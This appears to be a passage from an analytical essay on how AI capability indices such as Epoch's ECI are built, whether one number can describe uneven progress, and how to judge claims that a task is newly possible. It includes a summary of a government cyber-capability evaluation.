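The logistic curve also assumes that stronger models do better on every item. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this with three sets of six models, collecting 20 answers from each model to each item. On the science benchmark GPQA, a stronger model did worse than a weaker one on 48% to 58% of the items, by margins too large to attribute easily to chance. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the share was 4% to 8%, and chance alone could produce up to about 5%. Some of the items with these reversals had faulty questions or scoring. Many of the models were small, so the shares might differ for frontier models.

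### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, which treats a benchmark's percentage as the success rate on one large item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues estimated all three together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

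The method can link benchmarks across time as long as some models have taken both older and newer ones. This matters because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. An early model took only the old benchmark, a recent model took only the new one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the old and 12% on the new. Those scores put it 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's. The recent model is therefore 40 points more capable than the early one.

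This kind of link becomes unreliable when the connecting model scores close to the ceiling. In the example, recording the model's 88% on the old benchmark as 90% would change the result by about 2 points. If the model had scored 97%, recording that as 99% would change the result by 11 points.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

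Epoch switched to a new statistical method in November 2026. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published index is the average of those values (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The fit uses the same curve as before but now also estimates how noisy each benchmark is.

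Since the ECI uses benchmark totals, the new model and the rival from the 200-item example would both enter it as 0.88. If someone had published the 10 hard items as a separate benchmark, the new model would score 50% there and the rival zero, and the index would treat them very differently. So whether the ECI can show a new ability depends partly on how test authors have divided tasks among benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 was well suited to showing a new ability because its problems were scored separately from easier ones.

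### Saturated tests and specialised models

Two of Epoch's example benchmarks show how saturation affects the index. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model therefore needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

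The curves predict that a model at 169 would score about 99.3% on ARC-AGI and 87% on WeirdML, while a model at 174 would score about 99.8% and 91%. ARC-AGI, which has the steeper curve, separates models well around its own difficulty but hardly distinguishes these two. It is still worth keeping in the data because it helps place older models and connects their part of the scale to the later part.

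The probability distribution in the new fit can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.1% or 99.9%. It could as easily have chosen 99.99% as the upper limit. With ARC-AGI's slope, the gap between 99.9% and 99.99% is equivalent to 11 ECI points. Noise and the model's other scores should reduce the effect on the final index, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the results.

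Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so as benchmarks saturate, the index will need a steady supply of harder ones to rate the best models. But a benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Once a model does well on such a benchmark, a new fit may raise the model's estimated capability, lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, or both.

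Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. On these figures, a programmer choosing between the two by the general index would have picked Astra, despite its lower software engineering score.

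### What the index shows for recent models

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has the highest published ECI, 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, which is 3 points higher than the score Lee gave Astra earlier. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, but new benchmark results can also change a model's index because Epoch fits all the data together.

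The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Astra has a 99% probability of being ahead of Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities compare models on the index's single scale, so they don't show which model is better at a particular job.

The table shows estimates that Epoch AI published before it changed its method, because they help in understanding why scores differed from users' judgments in late 2025.

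| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 145.2–148.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
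| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 3 points above Sonnet 4.5, level with GPT-5.1 and 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 scored about 3 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Epoch estimates that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the best score would rise by almost 5 points in four months. The ECI therefore shows nothing unusual when, in Willison's view, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 crossed a capability line. Either the index failed to capture a real change in programming, or general capability did not change in this way and users were responding to something narrower.

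The 5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra looks large by the same trend, which implies a gain of only about two and a half points in the nine or ten weeks between their releases. Bogaart and colleagues also find Fable 5.2 above the trend, but caution that it is a single data point.

### Whether a leap has a fixed size

Calling 5 points a large gain assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

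An interval scale is one on which equal differences always stand for equal amounts. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, but finishing places in a race are not, since the winner may be a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. Benchmarks can often show which model is better, but Lewis argues that calling an improvement "a big leap" requires more than a ranking, and that the data do not provide it.

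In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the distances between models, and it makes the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as large as the step from 73% to 88%. A straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, would make the second step only about two-thirds as large as the first. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found that they fitted almost equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%. Lewis thinks the choice between them affects the broad picture only slightly, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

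He is more concerned that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. If progress slowed but newer benchmarks had steeper slopes, small improvements in capability would still produce large rises in score. The ECI can distinguish this from faster progress only if we assume that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in position and width. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

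Lewis uses this to question Epoch's finding that progress accelerated from 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with a surge of new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from testing reasoning models on tasks that suit them. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if the acceleration were real and the fit had handled the steeper benchmarks correctly.

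The same advance can also look much larger on one scale than on another. Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, that one release would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis treats this as a reason not to read the time horizon as a linear measure of capability.

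A claim that a task is newly possible avoids part of this problem. Suppose a model completes a certain type of program repair in 60% of attempts, and its predecessor did so in 1%. That difference has a clear meaning without a common scale of capability. An interval scale is needed only to compare the size of this advance with that of an advance on a different kind of task.

### How index makers can reply

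One defence is that an index is useful if it predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The benchmarks that did better than the index had at most 13 models each, which makes a high figure easier to get by luck. An arbitrary mixture of scores would be unlikely to predict an outside measure this well.

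This is good evidence that the index captures something many tests share. It is weaker evidence that the scale's intervals are equal, since a stretched version of the scale could make the same predictions if the formula were changed to match. Lewis also argues that the time horizon may contain the same distortion as the ECI, because its longer tasks probably separate models more sharply than its short ones. A model's total can also match the prediction even if it solved unexpected items, as with the five hard items in the example.

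*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI to argue that time-horizon forecasts based on ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If this is right, a record ECI would be poor evidence that a model can do much longer research projects, though the index could still predict benchmark scores well.

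Index makers can also point to consistency. Epoch's change of method moved scores only slightly on average. Krsteski and colleagues built their own capability scores from task-level data, and their ranking correlated at 0.84 with the ECI's. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose steadily over time, although their method used no release dates. The first two results suggest the approximate order of models does not depend heavily on one method or dataset. The steady rise is more ambiguous, because it could partly result from test authors repeatedly writing benchmarks slightly too hard for current models.

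A more direct check would be to build the index separately from older and newer benchmarks and see whether both versions give the same distances between the same models. Lewis considered splitting the benchmarks this way but did not do it, because he thought splitting such sparse data would add enough noise to hide even a real change in the trend.

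## Whether one number can describe uneven progress

Even if every point on an index stood for the same amount of capability, the index might not show which abilities had changed. Many people who work with AI models say that progress is too uneven for a single number to describe, with large gains on some tasks and little or none on others. They argue that abilities such as proving theorems, operating a computer and reading a diagram differ in kind, so a model can have one without the others, and that models improve on these abilities at different rates. They also argue that an index gives weight to whichever abilities test authors happened to write tests for. If all this is true, two models with the same index score can suit very different jobs, and a large gain in one ability may barely change the score.

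The argument is much weaker if one underlying ability drives performance on nearly all tasks. Every test would then rank models in much the same order, so the choice of tests would hardly matter.

### The jagged frontier

The usual name for uneven progress, jaggedness, comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023). The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI can do and tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. In the paper's experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic business tasks, some of them with GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers considered within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a business case that the researchers chose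 because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

The experiment tested people working with one model on two kinds of task, so it showed that professionals could misjudge the frontier, but not what shape the frontier had. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, now applies the term to AI abilities in general. He argues that a single weak ability can prevent AI from doing a whole job, and that the job can suddenly become possible once a new model removes the weakness.

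### How far benchmarks agree

The best evidence for a single ability is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. Across 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in Epoch AI's newsletter), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and programming depended on quite separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

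Epoch accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs varies less by chance than the correlation for any one pair, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the result.

Release dates are a bigger problem. In the invented example below, the two models from each year swap places between mathematics and programming.

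| Model | Released | Rank in mathematics | Rank in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2022 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2019 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2019 | 6 | 5 |

With n models, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n × (n² − 1) )

Every difference here is 1, so the correlation is 0.83, which is higher than Epoch's median. But a buyer who used mathematics results to choose between two models of the same age would always pick the one that is worse at programming. The correlation is high only because the 2025 models beat the 2022 models at everything, and the 2022 models beat the 2019 models.

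Epoch gives the same warning about its own data. The time-horizon results it used run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests models on long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch also found a median correlation of 0.90 between its general index, the ECI, and individual benchmarks. This is less impressive because those benchmarks are inputs to the index, and the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

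### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis can show how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the researcher Greg Burnham applied this method to the data behind the ECI.

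The largest component held about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the larger ones ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like a plain average. Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, and apart from the largest, only one came close to standing out from chance. Models score high on that component if they do well at simulated office work and at operating a computer but badly on video questions, visual physics puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. A colleague recognised the pattern as "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

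Burnham is cautious about this "Claudiness", which was only borderline significant. He filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are, and he did not correct for release dates.

Burnham suggests two possible reasons why one component dominates. There may be a single deep ability behind many tasks, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case, but the results should differ for a company that concentrates on one field. If there is a single deep ability, its models should get better in other fields too. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Burnham takes as slight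 evidence that the abilities are separate.

A better test would be whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follow the general component. Burnham points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in models' training data and so can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for those models.

### Correcting for release date and size

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did correct for release dates. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis therefore used the 19 models with results on all of five well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line.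 This reduced the component's share to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71.

Models that were good for their time on one benchmark were therefore usually good for their time on the others, which is stronger evidence of a common factor than Epoch's uncorrected correlations. However, none of the five tests involves images, operating a computer or long tasks, the areas where Burnham found that Claude models differed from the rest. A wider set of tests might well have given a lower figure.

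The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, but seven models per period is a very small sample. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Noise matters more when scores are near the ceiling, so correlations can fall without any specialisation. No second component passed his significance test in any analysis with enough data to run it.

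He also reports that subtracting the general component turned seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this effect is arithmetic, though he reads it as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score, and each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must therefore be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

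Model size can inflate correlations, as release date can. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from a public leaderboard of open models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. When he removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In the raw scores, he found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. With his preferred method, which adjusts for size and converts percentages to a logistic scale, he found two large factors with 41% and 36%. But converting the scale without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, so the number of factors depends partly on the scale used for the scores. Lewis made a similar objection to the distances between models on the ECI.

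These corrections may also remove too much, because newer and larger models may really be more capable in general. The uncorrected correlations are the relevant ones for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, and they imply that the newer model will be better at nearly everything. The corrected ones are relevant for choosing between two models from the same month. At Krakauer's corrected average of 0.71, models' scores on one benchmark explain about half of the variation in their scores on another. That makes a general index useful to a buyer, but the model with the lower index could easily be better at a particular job.

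### An index with four axes

Including people in the comparison makes a single scale harder to defend. Most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. If ability were a single quantity, the tests could differ in difficulty, but people and models would still rank in the same order on both.

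One extension of the ECI, made by researchers outside Epoch, therefore gives every test taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a₁ to a₄, as well as a difficulty d and a score c that pure guessing would earn. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) / ( 1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)) )

With one ability and no guessing, this curve is almost the same as the ECI's. With four abilities, a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and the benchmark's weights determine how much.

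The researchers fitted the curve to AI models and to nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most on each: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In late summer 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one axis did.

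The details are less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test taker, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every axis and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently on the agentic axis. Nobody had tested the newest models on the benchmarks that define the question-answering axis. The results are good evidence that people and models together need more than one axis, but they don't establish that they need exactly four, or that models alone need that many.

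### Different rates and accidental weights

It is hard to show that abilities improve at different rates. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 9 points a year on the knowledge test MMLU and by 34 on the mathematics test MATH. But scores near a benchmark's ceiling can't rise quickly, so much of this difference may reflect the difficulty of the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. This is plausible, since developers can easily check a model's work in programming and mathematics during training, but it is hard to confirm because benchmarks need verifiable answers too.

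The effect of test selection is easier to show. RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average, ahead of models built specially for robots. In a look at the individual tasks, the newsletter Understanding Robots found that Astra did very well when a task required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths. According to the newsletter, even a couple more tasks of the kind Astra struggled with might have put another model first. RoboDojo has since separated the two types of system on its leaderboard.

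The ECI is less exposed to this because it isn't a plain average, and because language models' scores agree more closely across tasks. Understanding Robots attributes that agreement partly to the major developers all concentrating on programming and agentic tasks. If so, the single number works well partly because the companies have similar priorities, and it would become less informative if they specialised in different fields.

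### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates these disagreements. Anthropic considered the model so capable in cybersecurity that the company first gave access to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the model was very good at programming but wrote that it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which he called a broader measure.

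At the time, Epoch had not published a score for the model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports an outside estimate of about 161, which Todd had heard was probably slightly too high. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would give about 159 in April 2026, so the outside estimate does support Marcus.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger change in cyber capabilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,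 so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

The three completions are weak statistical evidence by themselves. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good and had three completions between them in 10 attempts each, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in 10. The difference in average steps and later results also suggest that Mythos Preview is better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of 10.

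AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend, but AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated break from the old one. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not measure how far above the trend it was.

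Marcus and AISI can both be right, because a large gain in one field can barely change a general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If cybersecurity made up a tenth of a general index and the model were on trend in everything else, the general index would be 0.7 months ahead. That is about 0.8 points on the ECI's trend, which is too little to notice given the uncertainty in recent models' scores.

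Averaging can also hide a first success within a single test. Epoch's cyber index uses the average number of steps that a model completes in the simulated attack, so it shows the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a rise from 50% to 69%. It does not show that a model had completed the whole attack for the first time. In a long chain of steps, average progress can rise moderately while the number of full completions goes from zero to several.

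How far a model appears to be ahead also depends on the trend line it is compared with. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from its own test results. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of earlier Anthropic models, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Todd suspected that the two indices disagreed because they contained different benchmarks, but a reader replied that the outside estimate was just Anthropic's figures converted to Epoch's scale. If so, Todd's other suggestion, that Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the ECI and caught up, is a better explanation. The model could then be far above Anthropic's trend but close to the trend for the whole industry. If the reader is right, Marcus's claim also rested on a conversion of Anthropic's own figures. Marcus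 relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that at least one older score on it didn't match Epoch's published figure.

Some of the disagreement came from people testing different versions of the model. Epoch AI found that an early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, while the one released in April was much better. Several of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were also nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only when harder ones appeared.

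A separate number for cybersecurity can hide uneven progress too. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known weakness in software. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it. Reports of serious weaknesses at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. On curl, which is heavily checked free software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools he had used before. Epoch concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but its practical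 advantage in finding weaknesses was unclear.

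## What it means that a task was impossible before

AISI could call Claude Mythos Preview the first model to finish "The Last Ones" because it had counted earlier models' attempts. Most people who say a task used to be impossible have no such count. They may have tried an older model only once or not at all, and those cases support very different conclusions.

| What happened with the earlier model | What this shows about its success rate |
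|---|---|
| It never completed the task in many attempts | Very low under those conditions |
| It completed the task, but too rarely to be useful | Low, but above zero |
| It failed once | Almost nothing |
| Nobody tried | Nothing |
| The harness or the budget got in the way | Low in that set-up, unknown in a better one |

A newly possible task is one that earlier models completed at a rate close to zero under stated conditions and that a new model completes at a useful rate. The earlier rate is almost never exactly zero. A language model draws each token at random, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any correct answer therefore has some probability above zero under any model. A task can thus be called impossible only for a limited number of attempts.

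What counts as a useful rate depends on costs. If every attempt costs the same and someone checks each result, the average cost of one success is

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $5 and a check costs $2. At a success rate of 1%, each success costs $700, and at 60% it costs about $12. If a person would do the job for $100, the model becomes worth using at a success rate of 7%. This assumes the check catches every failure. Where failures can go undetected and do harm, the required success rate is much higher.

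Untried tasks are easy to mistake for impossible ones. Earlier models may have been able to do some of what amazed the programmers who first tried coding agents over the December 2025 holidays.

### What failures prove

If a model has success rate p on a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. With any higher rate, a run of n failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

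p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one failure the bound is 95%, so the model might still succeed nearly every time. After ten failures it is about 26%, and after a hundred about 3%. (The 31% given earlier for zero successes in ten comes from a two-sided interval, which has a higher upper limit.) For more than about 30 attempts the bound is close to 3 divided by n, so a tester needs about 300 straight failures to bring it below 1%.

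Researchers have used long runs of failures to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successes. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models without this training matched trained ones when given enough attempts, which suggested that the training made models more reliable without giving them new abilities. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that this result depended on the task and the size of the model. On problems from the mathematics competition AIME, a small model without reinforcement learning caught up with its trained version, but a larger one never did.

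Some later results show clearer gains. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a model before and after reinforcement learning on 300 problems in writing formal specifications for programs, with up to 256 attempts per problem for each version. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one never solved, and failed only one that the earlier one solved. For each of the 33, the upper bound on the earlier version's success rate is about 1.2%.

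Those 33 problems meet the first half of the definition, but one success in 256 attempts is hardly a useful rate. The later version solved 88.2% of all the problems within eight attempts and 96.3% within 256, so it may still solve some of the 33 too rarely to be useful. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used more attempts, 4,096 per problem, and its newly trained model solved three AIME problems that two other versions never did. The other versions' success rates on those problems are therefore below 0.1%.

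Developers also care whether a model ever succeeds, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that training on a graph search task stalled when the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set let the model eventually solve the original task.

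### Choosing tasks because a model failed them

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If it attempts each task once, it fails about 70. If a tester reruns the model on those 70, it solves about 21. If the second run had used a new model of the same ability, the tester might have reported that the new model could do 30% of the tasks its predecessor couldn't.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. As with the 10 hard items earlier, choosing tasks by failure selects partly for bad luck. When success rates differ from task to task, the expected numbers are

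failures in the first run = Σ (1 − p)

successes when the same model retries those failures = Σ p × (1 − p)

Tasks that the model always or never solves add nothing to the second sum. If the model always solved 30 of the tasks and never solved the other 70, it would again fail 70 tasks on the first run, but it would solve none of them on the second. The size of the error therefore depends on how many tasks the model solves only some of the time.

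Data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents, suggest that real tasks are less misleading than the 30% example. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. When a model's attempts at a task usually end the same way, one failure is better evidence that the model cannot do the task. But some of the agreement could come from conditions the runs shared, such as a fault in the test machines.

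Repeating the first run helps remove tasks that the model failed only by bad luck. Suppose the model has a 30% success rate on 50 tasks and no chance on another 50. A single attempt at each leaves about 85 failures, and a rerun solves 10 or 11 of them. If the tester keeps only tasks that the model failed ten times in a row, about 51 remain, and a rerun solves fewer than one of them on average.

An easier remedy is to rerun the old model alongside the new one. If the old model solves 21 of the 70 failed tasks and the new one solves 35, only the difference of 14 can count as progress. This applies to any failure list (a collection of tasks kept to try on later models) and to tests that include only questions that current models failed.

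### How a small gain can open a long task

The twenty-step job described earlier became much easier when each step became more reliable. In longer jobs, improvements that are barely noticeable on short tests can have the same effect. If a job has 500 independent steps and all of them must go right, its success rate is the success rate of one step raised to the power of 500.

| Success rate per step | Expected errors on a test of 500 single steps | Success rate on a 500-step job |
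|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99.75% | 1.25 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |

The single-step test is already saturated. Even the first and last models in the table differ by only 0.9 points on it, about 1.9 standard errors by the formula for separate samples, and a few faulty items could hide the gap. But on the long job, one of these models almost always fails and the other usually succeeds.

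Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen overall success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently, a model with a 99.0% success rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step job. Near the ceiling, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible job about ten times as long. Progress on short benchmarks can therefore appear to slow while the length of feasible jobs keeps growing exponentially.

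### When steps depend on each other

Real steps are rarely independent, and a model can sometimes repair its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores both facts. To study long jobs directly, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, which had to answer without reasoning first, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

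Accuracy fell as the job went on, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, even for larger models. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem. In a version of the task with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, 432.

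Repair has the opposite effect. If a model notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the job falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − r). A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine errors in ten would complete the 500-step job 61% of the time, the same as a model that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports, from transcripts of agents' runs, that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, where they had once repeated actions that didn't work. So the objection changes the figures in the table, but a small gain in accuracy or repair can still make a long task possible.

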